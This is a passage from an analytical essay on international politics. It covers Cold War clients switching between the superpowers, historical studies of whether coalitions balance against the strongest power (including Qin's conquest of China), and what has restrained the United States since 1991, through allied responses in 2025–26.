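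The 1973 war gave the United States a reason to compete for Egypt, because it could press Israel to return the Sinai and the Soviet Union could not. The Soviet Union stopped military deliveries to Egypt in 1975, and Sadat cancelled the two countries' friendship treaty the next year. American aid to Egypt increased more than fivefold after Egypt and Israel agreed on a framework for peace at Camp David in 1978, according to *Hegemonic Competition with Carrots and Sticks* (Meyer and Wesseler, 2025). Egypt also got the Sinai back by 1982.

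### Somalia and Ethiopia trade places

In the early 1970s Somalia was a Soviet client and hosted a Soviet naval base at Berbera. Ethiopia had been an American client since 1953. Soldiers overthrew Ethiopia's emperor in 1974. In February 1977 President Carter cut military aid to the new government because of its abuses, and in April its leader, Mengistu Haile Mariam, closed American military facilities. He went to Moscow for weapons the next month.

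The Soviets hoped to keep both clients, but Somalia's ruler, Siad Barre, wanted Ethiopia's Somali-speaking Ogaden region and invaded it in July 1977. Moscow sided with Ethiopia, which was much larger. In November Siad Barre expelled his Soviet advisers and took back the base. The Soviet Union then sent Ethiopia about $1 billion in weapons, and Cuba sent about 15,000 soldiers. The Somalis had to withdraw in March 1978.

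Siad Barre broke with the Soviet Union before he had a new protector. The United States refused to arm him while his troops occupied Ethiopian territory. In 1980, after the Iranian revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had made bases in the region more valuable, it gave him about $40 million in military credits in return for the use of Berbera. Mengistu gained more by changing sides, but his government used its Soviet support to fight rebels and kill political opponents.

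### China and France

China was too large to need a protector in the same way. It signed an alliance and a $300 million loan agreement with the Soviet Union in 1950, but the two fell out over ideology, nuclear weapons and who should lead the communist world. Khrushchev withdrew Soviet advisers in 1960. China then spent a decade on bad terms with both superpowers, and tested its own atomic bomb in 1964.

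In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border, and Moscow hinted that it might attack Chinese nuclear sites. Mao Zedong's government then became interested in talking to Washington. Kissinger visited China in July 1971 and Nixon in February 1972. China got no aid programme like India's, but it became much less likely to face a Soviet attack alone. Its trade with the United States also grew, from under $100 million in 1972 to more than $2 billion in 1979. This was closer to balancing than to switching protectors, since China kept command of its own forces and took no orders from Washington.

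Patrons could also switch clients. Taiwan had been a loyal American ally since the 1950s, but the United States ended their defence treaty when it recognised the government in Beijing in 1979.

France showed that an ally could leave part of an alliance without joining the other side. In March 1966 President Charles de Gaulle announced that France would withdraw its forces from NATO's integrated command, under which an American general would direct them in war. He also ordered foreign troops and headquarters out of France by April 1967. But France stayed in the alliance, and its officers soon made plans to fight alongside NATO if war came. President Johnson withdrew the American forces and told his officials not to quarrel with de Gaulle in public.

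France had its own nuclear weapons, and West Germany stood between it and the Soviet army. The United States could hardly defend West Germany without defending France as well, so de Gaulle could withdraw from NATO's American-led military command at little risk of losing American protection. This is consistent with Olson and Zeckhauser's theory of alliances, since protecting one more ally behind the front line added little to NATO's defence costs. France did not rejoin the command until 2009.

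### When the patron blocked the exit

Hungary had a Soviet army on its territory when a revolt broke out in Budapest on 23 October 1956. According to notes from its meetings, the Soviet leadership was ready on 30 October to withdraw its troops and negotiate, but it reversed itself the next day. Khrushchev argued that a retreat would make the Soviet Union look weak, especially while Britain and France were attacking Egypt over the Suez Canal. On 1 November, as more Soviet troops crossed the border, Prime Minister Imre Nagy announced that Hungary was leaving the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact and becoming neutral. The Soviet army attacked on 4 November. It killed about 2,500 Hungarians, some 200,000 fled abroad, and the new government later hanged Nagy.

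The Soviet leaders had already decided to use force when Nagy made his declaration, although accounts often treat it as the cause of the invasion. The United States condemned the attack and took in refugees but would not risk a nuclear war for Hungary, so in practice Hungary had no rival protector.

Czechoslovakia's communist leader, Alexander Dubček, tried to avoid Nagy's mistake. In 1968 he relaxed censorship and promised a more open form of socialism, but he repeatedly said that the country would remain in the Warsaw Pact. Soviet, Polish, Hungarian and Bulgarian troops still invaded on the night of 20 August and killed more than a hundred people. Soviet leaders feared that a free press would eventually take the country out of their camp, whatever Dubček intended. A patron that can stop a client from leaving may also punish it for steps that could lead to its leaving.

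Yugoslavia escaped Soviet control in 1948 partly because it had a large army and no Soviet troops on its soil. Tito tacitly supported the Soviet intervention in Hungary but harshly criticised the one in Czechoslovakia, according to *United States gives military and economic aid to communist Yugoslavia*.

The United States also coerced states near home that it thought were changing sides. After Chileans elected the socialist Salvador Allende in 1970, Washington cut credit and aid, and the CIA funded opposition groups and newspapers. Meyer and Wesseler cite accounts that American pressure led to severe shortages and left about 30% of buses out of service for lack of parts. Allende's own spending caused much of Chile's inflation. He sought help from Moscow but received far less than he wanted. The Chilean army overthrew him in September 1973, and within a year Chile's votes at the United Nations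 had swung back towards the American position. The recent histories that Meyer and Wesseler cite attribute the coup more to Chilean officers than to the CIA, but American pressure had still made Allende easier to remove.

### Did competition restrain the patrons?

The broadest test comes from Meyer and Wesseler, in whose model each superpower can pay a country to side with it or threaten to cut off trade. A single superpower can use the threat to extort concessions, but if a second has equal economic power over the country, extortion fails because the country can play one threat off against the other. Payments should also be largest where the two are evenly matched. Where one dominates, its rival doesn't think the country is worth the money, and the dominant power has less need to pay.

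The Cold War record broadly fits the prediction about payments. Between 1955 and 1985, the United States committed $426 billion in aid to non-aligned countries and the Soviet Union committed $337 billion, in 2011 dollars. Non-aligned countries, as the study defines them, include most of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Of the 113 countries that received aid from either superpower, 72 received it from both. Aid was highest where the superpowers' trading power was more balanced, as in Egypt and Jordan, a pattern that was statistically significant in three of four versions of the test. Latin America, where the United States dominated trade, received relatively little.

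The superpowers' aid bought them only slight influence over how recipients voted at the United Nations. The study scores each country's votes from 0 (complete agreement with the Soviet Union) to 1 (complete agreement with the United States). At average levels of aid, moving a neutral country from 0.50 to 0.51 cost the United States about $120 million, and moving it to 0.55 cost more than $2.5 billion. In 1980, many large recipients of Soviet aid voted to condemn the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. A client was in a fairly good position if it could take money from both sides and still vote as it liked.

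But a patron might pay a government generously and still interfere in its affairs. The study also leaves out the Warsaw Pact countries, where patrons were least restrained, because those countries lacked political autonomy. Its results therefore apply to states that could leave their patron or at least lean toward its rival, and we can't use them to judge how often patrons prevented other states from trying to do so.

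The individual cases are better evidence of restraint. Khrushchev went to Belgrade to make amends for Stalin's bullying, and the Americans let Tito remain a communist. Each superpower moderated its demands because Yugoslavia could turn to the other. The evidence from Egypt is more mixed, since Dulles withdrew the American offer to fund the Aswan Dam even though he knew Moscow might replace it.

Rival protectors mainly benefited governments, and often not the people they governed. Meyer and Wesseler cite an earlier argument that donors could not credibly attach conditions to their aid, because a ruler who disliked the conditions could go to the other superpower. When Carter attached a condition in Ethiopia, Mengistu got his weapons from Moscow instead. A second patron that protects a country from foreign bullying may therefore also protect its ruler from foreign pressure to stop torturing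 people. The Soviet Union supported Saddam Hussein even while he was persecuting Iraqi communists.

Superpower competition also made some wars deadlier. Egypt fought Israel with Soviet weapons, and Somalia invaded Ethiopia with a Soviet-built army. Both wars grew out of the clients' own territorial claims. But Somalia's president, Siad Barre, probably would not have invaded without years of Soviet arms, and Ethiopia probably would not have recovered so fast without the Soviet airlift.

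Engerman argues that even peaceful aid damaged Indian politics, because ministries and factions sought foreign backers for their own projects and "used the Cold War as a development weapon." The physicist Homi Bhabha, for instance, played the Soviets against the Americans to advance India's nuclear programme, according to ThePrint. Tanvi Madan, one of the reviewers in Raghavan and colleagues, thinks Engerman may overstate how far foreign aid shaped India's economic policies. Another, Andreas Hilger, questions whether the rivalry over aid contributed to the decline of India's political institutions under Indira Gandhi, a decline that had plenty of domestic causes.

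Meyer and Wesseler also use their model to study what happens when one patron stops competing. They estimate how China would respond to the closure of USAID, the main American aid agency, starting from conditions in 2015–19. The model predicts that China would try to win over a few of the countries that had lost American money, such as Liberia and Colombia. In most countries it would cut its own aid, because it could keep their support for less. Burundi, for example, would lose American aid worth about 2% of its economy, and Chinese aid to the country would fall by about 13%.

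## How often do coalitions against the strongest power fail?

Cold War clients could change sides because neither superpower had beaten the other. These escapes are a poor guide to how often coalitions stop the strongest power, since historians write more about the dramatic ones. Counts that cover longer periods are more useful, especially if they include places where one state conquered all the rest.

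### Land powers and sea powers

The political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson studied whether Europe's great powers allied against the strongest of them over the five centuries from 1495. In *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), they report that the great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to hegemony in Europe, but not against leading land powers that were further from it. A state could therefore be the strongest on the continent for a long time without facing a coalition.

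That is only moderately good news for a guarantor's subjects, because a guarantor well short of dominating everyone could commit many abuses before the other large states reacted. An alliance may also form and then lose, as most of the coalitions against France did between 1792 and 1809.

The pattern at sea was nearly the reverse. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) found that opposing coalitions became fewer and smaller when naval power became more concentrated in one state. Great powers also allied with the leading sea power more often, and in larger numbers, than against it. Levy and Thompson think this is because sea powers mostly want access to markets, while a strong land power may want its neighbours' territory.

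Some of these alliances probably formed more because of a land power than because of the sea power. Britain, for instance, had the strongest navy in the world when it paid Austria, Prussia and Russia to fight Napoleon. Those three were siding with one very strong state against another that had recently occupied Vienna and Berlin. A sea power that is mild towards other great powers may also be brutal to everyone else, as Britain sometimes was in building its empire.

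In a 2011 exchange with Levy and Thompson, David Blagden raised three objections. First, leading sea powers have often been islands, so their rivals may have felt safe because the sea power's army would have to cross water to reach them. Second, a state can respond to a strong fleet without an ally by building its own warships. Third, it can use mines, submarines and coastal guns to keep the fleet away from its shores. A count of alliances misses all of this. But a state that only defends its own coast does little for anyone else, so the objections are better evidence that states resist a strong power than that they form coalitions against it.

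### Eight studies from outside modern Europe

Scholars developed balance-of-power theory mainly to explain modern Europe, so European evidence can't show whether it holds elsewhere. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) therefore compares eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) presents the same project as a book.

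They define hegemony as one unit's effective control over another's foreign policy, so a hegemon can leave its subjects to govern themselves at home, much as a guarantor does. They class a system as hierarchical if one power dominates most of it, even if some peoples on the edges remain free. They count an alliance as balancing only if it aims to check the state that might dominate everyone. They class a small kingdom that joins that state to fight a hated neighbour as bandwagoning, even if the kingdom sees this as self-defence.

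The eight studies cover seven regions and periods, because two of them are about Rome:

| Region and period | Strongest power | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Near East, 900–600 BC | Assyria | It came to dominate most of the region, then fell |
| Greece, fifth century BC | Persia | It failed to conquer mainland Greece |
| Mediterranean, around 200 BC and after | Rome | It conquered the whole coast |
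| India, 600–232 BC | Magadha | Its Maurya kings ruled most of the subcontinent |
| China, 656–221 BC | Qin | It conquered every rival |
| The Americas, AD 1400–1800 | The Aztecs and Incas | Each dominated its own region until Spain conquered it |
| East Asia, AD 1300–1900 | China | It was pre-eminent for long periods |

Kaufman and colleagues write that the outcome in their cases "over and over again is hegemony, not balance." Greece's escape from Persia is the clear exception.

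Some of the reasons they discuss, such as buck-passing and bandwagoning, are familiar from the theory of alliances, but the book adds a problem of recognition. When several states are trying to expand, nobody can be sure which is the real threat, and a coalition against one may make it easier for another to expand. A state may reasonably side with a distant power against a slightly weaker neighbour, and so destroy the only rival able to stop that power.

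Administration matters too. If a conqueror can tax and conscript the people it conquers, each victory makes the next one easier. Otherwise, it may spend more on holding its conquests than it gains from them. Rivals can try to copy the conqueror's methods, but nobles and officials who would lose from the reforms have strong reasons to obstruct them.

The main check on the strongest power is the arrival of new opponents. An expanding empire reaches peoples who were once too far away to matter, and some of them form states to resist it. In modern Europe, Russia and later the United States joined from the edges and helped stop states at the centre from dominating the continent.

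Eight cases are enough to disprove the idea that independent states always return to a balance, but not to estimate how often balancing fails. The editors chose them because specialists in international relations had neglected them, and several are famous because an empire won. Empires also leave more records than the small states that avoided them.

How a case ended can also be misleading. Suppose a system of independent states has a 10% chance of falling to a conqueror in any given century. It will probably survive the next century, but it has about a 65% chance of falling within ten. Balancing could therefore work most of the time and the system could still usually end in conquest, because a conqueror needs to succeed only once.

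*W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a Duck of Minerva blog post about a review of four books on the subject, concludes that the stronger versions of the theory are inconsistent with the evidence. A weak version might be consistent with it if it drops the assumption that efforts to balance will produce a balance. China before 221 BC is probably the best example of such efforts failing, because its states did try to balance.

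### How Qin conquered China

For more than three hundred years before 340 BC, the Chinese states kept any one of them from taking over, so balancing seemed to work rather well. The political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui's account in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* starts in 656 BC, when an alliance led by Qi checked the southern state of Chu. Jin checked Chu again in 632. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506 but overreached, and its neighbour Yue conquered it in 473. When Wei attacked Zhao and then Han in the middle of the fourth century, Qi intervened both times and defeated Wei.

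Qin, in the far west, had been one of the weaker great powers, and between 419 and 385 BC it lost important land along the Yellow River to Wei. In 356 it began reforms, most of which its rivals had already tried in part. Qin removed the nobility from the administration and appointed officials on merit. It organised the country into prefectures, counties, townships and villages, so that the court could reach individual households. It gave land to every registered man and then taxed almost everything above subsistence, by one estimate nearly two-thirds of what a household produced. Qin also introduced universal conscription. Soldiers could earn land, honours and servants by winning, and they faced torture or death for desertion.

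Qin was mostly on the defensive before the reforms and attacked much more often afterwards. It started 11 of the 161 wars involving a great power (7%) between 656 and 357 BC, and 51 of 95 (54%) between 356 and 221 BC. It usually took nearby land first and used it as a base for the next attack, which kept its supply lines short.

In the 330s and 320s BC some diplomats began to argue for *hezong*, an alliance of the weaker states (Chu, Han, Qi, Wei, Yan and Zhao) against Qin. Qin responded with *lianheng*, a policy of dividing them through separate deals. Zhang Yi, who advised Qin's king, thought the alliance was hopeless because "even blood brothers fight over money." He had a point, since the six states fought one another in 27 of the 95 wars, and Qin often invaded one of them while it was busy with another.

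In 312 BC Chu and Qi, the two strongest states, were allies. Qin's king offered Chu's king 600 *li* of territory to break with Qi (a *li* is about half a kilometre). Chu broke the alliance, but Qin handed over only 6 *li*. Chu's king launched two badly planned campaigns in revenge, and Qi did not help him. He lost both, along with two cities and 600 *li* of his own territory. Qin had used a cruder trick on Wei in 341 BC, when Qin's commander invited Wei's commander to peace talks and took him prisoner. Stories like these may be embellished, but Chu and Wei did lose ground to a state that had been weaker than either.

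Qin also benefited from not looking like the main danger. Qi had been the leading state since 341 BC, and Qin caught up with it only in about 288. Qin then used the other states' willingness to form alliances to turn them against Qi, and a coalition crushed Qi in 284. The coalition successfully balanced against a state that had been trying to dominate the others, but it also removed Qin's strongest rival. By then Qin had already destroyed the best troops of Han and Wei. In 279 it seized the western half of Chu.

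Zhao could still have resisted. It had created an independent cavalry in 307 BC, but it used its army to conquer a smaller neighbour, Zhongshan, and to expand in the north. In 279 Zhao agreed to a peace that let Qin invade Chu without risking an attack from behind. Qin attacked Zhao in 262. After two years without a victory, Qin bribed high officials in Zhao to have its capable commander dismissed, and in 260 Qin won a crushing victory. Qin made a policy of killing defeated soldiers in huge numbers so that the losing state could not recover quickly.

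Hui estimates that by 257 BC Qin held about half of the territory and was stronger than its six rivals combined. Even so, an alliance under a single general from Wei coordinated well enough to beat Qin in 247 and push it back to the Yellow River. Qin then bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. Wei's king dismissed him, the alliance dissolved, and no effective one formed against Qin again.

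Qin fought 51 wars of expansion and faced only eight allied responses. It defeated or broke up five of these alliances. The other three beat Qin, but not badly enough to stop it. The philosopher Han Fei, who lived during the last decades of the struggle, thought that submitting to Qin and helping others resist it were both ruinous, because a state that submitted lost its territory piece by piece and one that kept rescuing weak neighbours wore out its own army.

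From 236 BC Qin switched from gradual expansion to rapid conquest. Its strategist Li Si advised King Zheng to destroy the other states quickly, before they could recover and form another alliance. When these campaigns began, Han and Wei were each no bigger than a single prefecture. Qin used bribes as well as armies, and its victims fought alone. Han fell in 230, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223, Yan in 222 and Qi in 221. All six states had fairly orderly administrations, so Qin could easily turn them into prefectures and counties. King Zheng took the title of First Emperor.

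### Why did Napoleon fail where Qin succeeded?

Hui argues that Europe kept its independent states partly because its would-be conquerors were bad at conquest. The French kings and the Habsburgs hired mercenaries, borrowed at ruinous rates and sold public offices. These methods raised armies quickly but weakened the state. Unpaid troops mutinied, and officials who had bought their posts pocketed much of the revenue. European rulers could win battles against weaker neighbours but rarely kept what they took.

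The French Revolution introduced conscription, national taxation and promotion on merit, as Qin had done. But France made these changes all at once, which alarmed the rest of Europe, while Qin's reforms had looked like a more thorough version of what other states were doing. Napoleon also depended much more on allies than Qin did, and they supplied about half of the 600,000 men he took to Russia in 1812. King Zheng of Qin raised 600,000 men from his own people to invade Chu, although France alone may have had more inhabitants than all the Chinese states combined.

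Needing allies also made Napoleon less ruthless towards armies he had beaten. He left Prussia and Austria with the means to rebuild because he might later need their help. This weakens the hope that a strong power will become gentler as it becomes more self-sufficient. Napoleon's dependence on Bavarian and Prussian soldiers also meant that their rulers could withdraw support he needed, while Qin's victims had no such support to withdraw.

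Hui rejects geography and culture as alternative explanations for the difference. Mountain ranges and great rivers divided China, just as mountains and seas divided Europe, and Christian Europe had a common culture to some extent, as the Chinese states did. These replies are reasonable, but two cases that differ in so many ways can't settle the matter. China also had no equivalent of Britain, a rich state that the conqueror's army could not reach and that could pay for one coalition after another.

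Rome rose partly through coalitions against other powers, which, as in China, removed one danger but left a bigger one with no rival. Around 201 BC Rhodes and Pergamon, a kingdom in what is now western Turkey, asked Rome for help against Philip V of Macedon. With Greek allies each time, Rome defeated Philip in 197 and then Antiochus III, whose kingdom stretched from Turkey to Iran. Most of these allies were sensibly balancing against the nearest threat. By 168 Rome had abolished the Macedonian monarchy, and in 146 it destroyed Corinth and broke up the Achaean League, which had helped it against Philip.

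### Has a coalition of subjects ever brought down a hegemon?

Qin's and Rome's opponents recognised the danger late, spent much of their strength fighting one another, and faced a conqueror that grew faster than they did. They might have survived any one of these problems, but the problems made each other worse. Every year of delay gave the conqueror more land and soldiers, and a stronger conqueror had more to offer deserters. After the last independent state fell, nobody within reach could rescue the conqueror's subjects.

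Subjects have helped overthrow hegemons, but usually alongside an outside power. Assyria had controlled Babylonia on and off for generations when the Babylonians rebelled. They allied with the Medes, a people from what is now Iran, and together they destroyed the Assyrian capital, Nineveh, in 612 BC. In Mexico, many thousands of local people joined a few hundred Spaniards to take the Aztec capital in 1521. Some had been Aztec subjects, and others, such as the Tlaxcalans, had been fighting the Aztecs for decades. The German princes who broke with Napoleon in 1813 also had outside help.

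The Theban victory over Sparta at Leuctra is the best example of former subjects winning more or less by themselves. But Sparta had controlled Thebes for only a few years and was a much weaker hegemon than Qin or Rome.

The victors were not always better off afterwards. Babylon soon had an empire of its own, and the Spaniards went on to rule the people who had helped them.

Internal revolts brought down Qin without outside help. The First Emperor kept expanding his empire after 221 BC, and to do so he imposed heavy taxes, forced labour and military service on his subjects. Many of them faced hunger or death even if they obeyed, so they had little to lose by rebelling. Revolts spread across the empire after the emperor's death, and the dynasty collapsed in 206 BC.

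The rebels restored the old system of independent states only briefly. One of their leaders, Liu Bang, defeated the others and founded the Han dynasty. According to Hui, the administration Qin had built made it much easier to reunite the empire.

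## What restrained the United States when no coalition formed against it?

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, which left the United States as the only superpower. No great powers formed an alliance against it in the next three decades, although two American political scientists expected its dominance to be challenged. Kenneth Waltz, whose theory holds that states balance against concentrated power, expected them to do so again. Christopher Layne predicted in 1993 that new great powers would end American dominance by about 2010.

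But the United States didn't behave like Qin. It fought several wars against much weaker states, but it did not annex its neighbours or take tribute from Europe. Perhaps it never wanted to, but if it did, something other than a hostile coalition restrained it.

### How large was the American lead?

In *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009) call a system unipolar when one state's resources put it clearly in a class by itself. That state must lead in every important kind of strength, including population, wealth, armed forces and competent institutions. The term describes resources rather than influence, so a unipolar state may still fail to get its way.

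The 2006 figures below come from Ikenberry and colleagues, and the 2024 figures are approximate.

| | 2006 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of world output | 27.5% | 26% |
| Chinese share of world output | 5.5% | 17% |
| American share of world military spending | 46% | 37% |
| Chinese share of world military spending | 4% | 12% |

The American share of world output has hardly changed, and China's has tripled. The United States still spends about three times as much on its armed forces as China does, but it spreads them around the world, while China keeps most of its own close to home. Scholars therefore disagree about whether the system is still unipolar.

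### Was the lead too large to challenge?

William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that other states were not balancing against the United States because matching its power would have been too great a burden. Geography made balancing harder, because a state in Europe or Asia that armed itself to match the United States would alarm its neighbours first, and they would probably turn to Washington for help. This fits Levy and Thompson's finding that great powers more often ally with the leading sea power than against it.

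In *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (2011), Fiammenghi describes the relationship between power and safety as a curve with three parts. A state becomes safer as it grows stronger, then less safe as others combine against it, and then safer again when no possible coalition can beat it. At that point its rivals have little choice but to bandwagon.

The United States was probably not too strong for a coalition to balance. In 2006 China, Japan, Germany, Russia, France and Britain together spent about $277 billion on defence, just over half of the American $529 billion. But their combined economies were larger, at about $15.5 trillion against $13.2 trillion. If all six had spent 4.1% of their output on defence, as the United States did, they would have spent about $635 billion. The political scientist T. V. Paul argues in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy*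 (2005) that nuclear-armed states need only rough equality to balance one another, and he sees no clear reason why China and Russia couldn't have balanced the United States together.

Russia and China might have wanted to challenge the United States, but they spent only about a sixth as much. The lead was too large for them only because the other four states, Japan, Germany, France and Britain, were American allies and didn't want to challenge it.

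China's growth offers a partial test. If the size of the American lead prevented balancing, balancing should increase as the lead shrinks. China has built a large navy and drawn closer to Russia, though the two have no mutual defence treaty. But Japan, India and Australia have also strengthened their military ties with the United States as China has grown, as we would expect from Wohlforth's argument about neighbours.

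### Did the United States threaten anyone's survival?

Paul thinks the major powers didn't form a military coalition against the United States because they weren't afraid of losing their independence. They saw it as a constrained hegemon. Its democratic institutions and domestic politics limited what it could do, but the most important constraint was the nuclear weapons that some of the other powers had.

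This explains French and German behaviour well, since neither country expected an American invasion. It is less convincing for Russia. Paul wrote in 2005 that NATO's expansion into eastern Europe had not drawn a strong reaction from Moscow. Russia invaded Georgia three years later and Ukraine in 2014 and 2022, and its government cited NATO's expansion as one of its reasons. Scholars still argue about how much Russia acted from fear and how much from ambition.

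Weak states on bad terms with Washington had far more to fear. Monteiro (2014), in *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, argues that nuclear weapons could make American dominance last, but that this dominance would probably produce frequent conflict. During the Cold War, a state that defied one superpower could often get weapons and some protection from the other. With only one superpower, a weak state that defies it must give in or defend itself alone. The weak state may try to get nuclear weapons as a substitute for a patron, which gives the superpower a reason to attack before it succeeds.

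Iraq had been a Soviet client for years, but when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Soviet Union was weak and wanted Western help, so it voted at the United Nations to authorise force against Iraq. The United States fought in 13 of the 22 years after 1989. In 2011 it helped overthrow Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, less than eight years after he agreed to give up his nuclear programme. It has not attacked North Korea, which tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The bomb may not be the only reason, because North Korea also has a treaty with China and can shell Seoul. In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and later that year the United States went to war with Iran. Russia and China were friendly with both governments but didn't go to war for either.

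Paul's and Monteiro's arguments are compatible, because the same power can reassure France and frighten Iraq. As long as it leaves the strong states alone, they have little reason to risk a war for the weak ones. The Mytileneans described Athens treating its allies in much the same way.

### Did the United States bind itself?

John Ikenberry argues that other states did not need to balance against the United States because they could influence it, both through its own political system and through international institutions. A state that has just won a major war can take what it wants or agree to rules that limit what it takes. If it accepts the rules, weaker states have less reason to fear that it will dominate or abandon them. In return, they accept its leadership, so it has less need to coerce them.

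A dispute over steel is good evidence that trade rules restrained the United States partly because others could penalise it for breaking them. In 1995 the United States, which then had no great-power rival, joined the new World Trade Organization (WTO), whose judges could authorise other members to retaliate against unfair tariffs. President George W. Bush put tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the WTO ruled against them the next year. The European Union then threatened tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, including oranges from Florida, a state Bush needed to win in the next election. He withdrew the steel tariffs in December 2003.

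The United States could also weaken or leave the institutions that restrained it. Under President Trump, it blocked the appointment of new judges to the WTO's appeals body, so the body could no longer hear cases after December 2019. In Trump's second term, between January 2025 and May 2026, it left or suspended its participation in 66 international organisations and other bodies.

Other states sometimes kept agreements going after the United States left. In 2017 Trump withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a planned trade agreement, and expected it to collapse. The other eleven countries went ahead without the United States, and with Britain they now account for about 15% of world trade, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Will U.S. Allies Succeed in Hedging Against the United States?* (2026). American exporters may eventually lose sales as a result, but the agreement does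 not limit American conduct.

Ikenberry's argument explains American behaviour well for the period when American leaders thought the rules served their interests. The rules protect weaker states much less from a president who thinks otherwise, since breaking them may not harm the United States until after that president has left office.

### Soft balancing over Iraq

Soft balancing means obstructing a hegemon through diplomacy, institutions and economic policy, without a military alliance. The political scientist Robert Pape argued in 2005 that states were using such methods to delay and frustrate American military plans. They could deny American forces the use of their territory, slow Washington down with diplomatic procedure, or make trade arrangements that excluded the United States. Paul adds that soft balancing carries an implicit threat, because these limited coalitions could become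 military alliances if the United States went too far.

Paul's two examples are Kosovo and Iraq. In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia without the UN Security Council's approval because Russia and China opposed the plan. In the winter of 2002–03, France, Germany and Russia opposed an invasion of Iraq, and the United States and Britain couldn't get the votes for a resolution authorising it. Turkey's parliament also refused to let about 62,000 American soldiers attack Iraq from the north.

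American troops invaded anyway on 20 March 2003 and took Baghdad three weeks later. The opposition had made the war more expensive for the United States, but it had not saved the Iraqi government or delayed the invasion by much. Other countries had paid about $54 billion of the $61 billion cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Security Council had approved. The United States paid for most of the 2003 war itself.

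Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, object that a state can obstruct American policy without balancing American power. They argue that an action counts as soft balancing only if the state would not take it were the United States less powerful; otherwise it is ordinary bargaining. They suggest four other reasons for obstructing American policy: economic interests, regional security, disagreement about the policy itself, and domestic politics.

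All four motives were present in the Iraq dispute. Russian companies had oil contracts with Saddam Hussein's government. Turkey worried that a war would lead to a Kurdish state on its border. The French government thought an invasion would make terrorism worse. German Chancellor Gerhard Schröder had narrowly won re-election in 2002 after campaigning against the war. Any of these governments might have acted the same way if the United States had been half as strong.

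Brooks and Wohlforth also found no evidence that fear of American power explained Russian help for Iran's nuclear programme, Russia's partnerships with China and India, or military cooperation within the European Union. Allies had obstructed the United States during the Cold War too. In the decade after 1962, France left NATO's military command and bought large amounts of American gold to undermine the dollar's role, and the main European allies refused to help in Vietnam. Few people took this as a sign that the allies were becoming America's rivals, because they could compare it with Soviet behaviour.

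This dispute matters for predicting how other states will respond when a hegemon abuses its power. If France and Germany were balancing against the United States, they should have moved further away from it after the invasion of Iraq showed how freely it could use its power. If they were bargaining over one war, the quarrel should have faded, and it did. France rejoined NATO's command in 2009, and neither country formed an alliance with Russia. Brooks and Wohlforth seem to have been right about the European allies, at least until 2025. They agreed with their opponents that the United States should show restraint, but thought American leaders would have to see restraint as in their country's long-term interest, because other powers weren't going to force it on them.

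### How allies responded to pressure in 2025 and 2026

America's alliances survived Trump's first term, from 2017 to 2021. France, Germany, Japan and South Korea barely changed their defence spending or their alignment. *How Much Abuse Can America's Allies Take?*, an essay published in December 2025, explains that they accommodated him because loosening ties with the United States seemed more dangerous.

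His second term was a harder test because he also made claims on allied territory. He suggested that Canada should become an American state and that the United States should take over Greenland, a self-governing part of Denmark. In January 2026 he threatened tariffs on eight European countries that had supported Denmark. In a report quoted by Lawfare (2026), Denmark's intelligence service warned that American military force "even against allies" could no longer be ruled out. If Paul is right that states form military coalitions when they fear for their sovereignty, the allies now had a reason to form one.

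Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made the best-known appeal for a common response. "Middle powers must act together," he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that month, "because if we're not at the table, we're on the menu." He got a standing ovation, according to *Mark Carney's campaign for middle powers* (Dyer, 2026). In June, Carney urged middle powers not to compete for Washington's favour, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Carney* (2026). Underbidding of this kind makes it easy for a guarantor to divide its subjects. He also pointed out that Canada and the European Union together had an economy about as large as America's and a defence budget twice China's.

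But turning these resources into a coalition is hard. Dyer thought in September that Carney's campaign was still in its "poetic phase," and GZERO Media's *Stuck in the middle?* (2026) observed that the middle powers first had to work out how to cooperate. Carney wanted Canada to become the EU's first associate member, a status short of full membership. Trump called the idea a "hostile act" and threatened heavy tariffs on Europe (St. George, *Trump calls potential EU-Canada partnership a 'hostile act,' threatens heavy tariffs*, 2026). At a summit in Montreal on 30 October, Canada and the EU launched an "Alliance for the Future," with agreements on digital trade and investment in minerals. The joint declaration left out associate status, which some European governments had resisted, according to ABC News' *Carney expects to conclude talks in June* (2026). Carney still expected to conclude the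 negotiations in June 2027.

#### Rearmament

European governments have raised defence spending and want to buy more weapons at home. They have also discussed a shared nuclear deterrent, in case the American one is no longer reliable. France and Britain agreed to cooperate on nuclear weapons to deter Russia, and Pakistan and Saudi Arabia signed a defence pact, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Fighting Without Friends* (2026).

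Little of this is aimed at the United States. Trump has demanded that Europe spend more, and European armies are preparing for a possible war with Russia. Brooks and Wohlforth quote John Mearsheimer, another political scientist, who wrote in 2001 that American allies had started to act more independently because they feared Washington might prove unreliable in a crisis. His explanation fits 2026 rather well, and the fear he describes is nearly the opposite of fearing American domination.

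Europe also still needs American weapons. Portugal ruled out the American F-35 fighter in spring 2025 because it doubted the United States would be a reliable supplier. By the end of the year it was going ahead with the purchase.

#### China

Carney visited Beijing in January 2026, and Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, followed soon after. Carney got lower Chinese tariffs on canola oil and opened Canada's market to Chinese electric cars. Starmer got China to halve its duty on British whisky and dropped his opposition to a large new Chinese embassy in London. The gains were modest, and neither country was about to replace American protection with Chinese protection.

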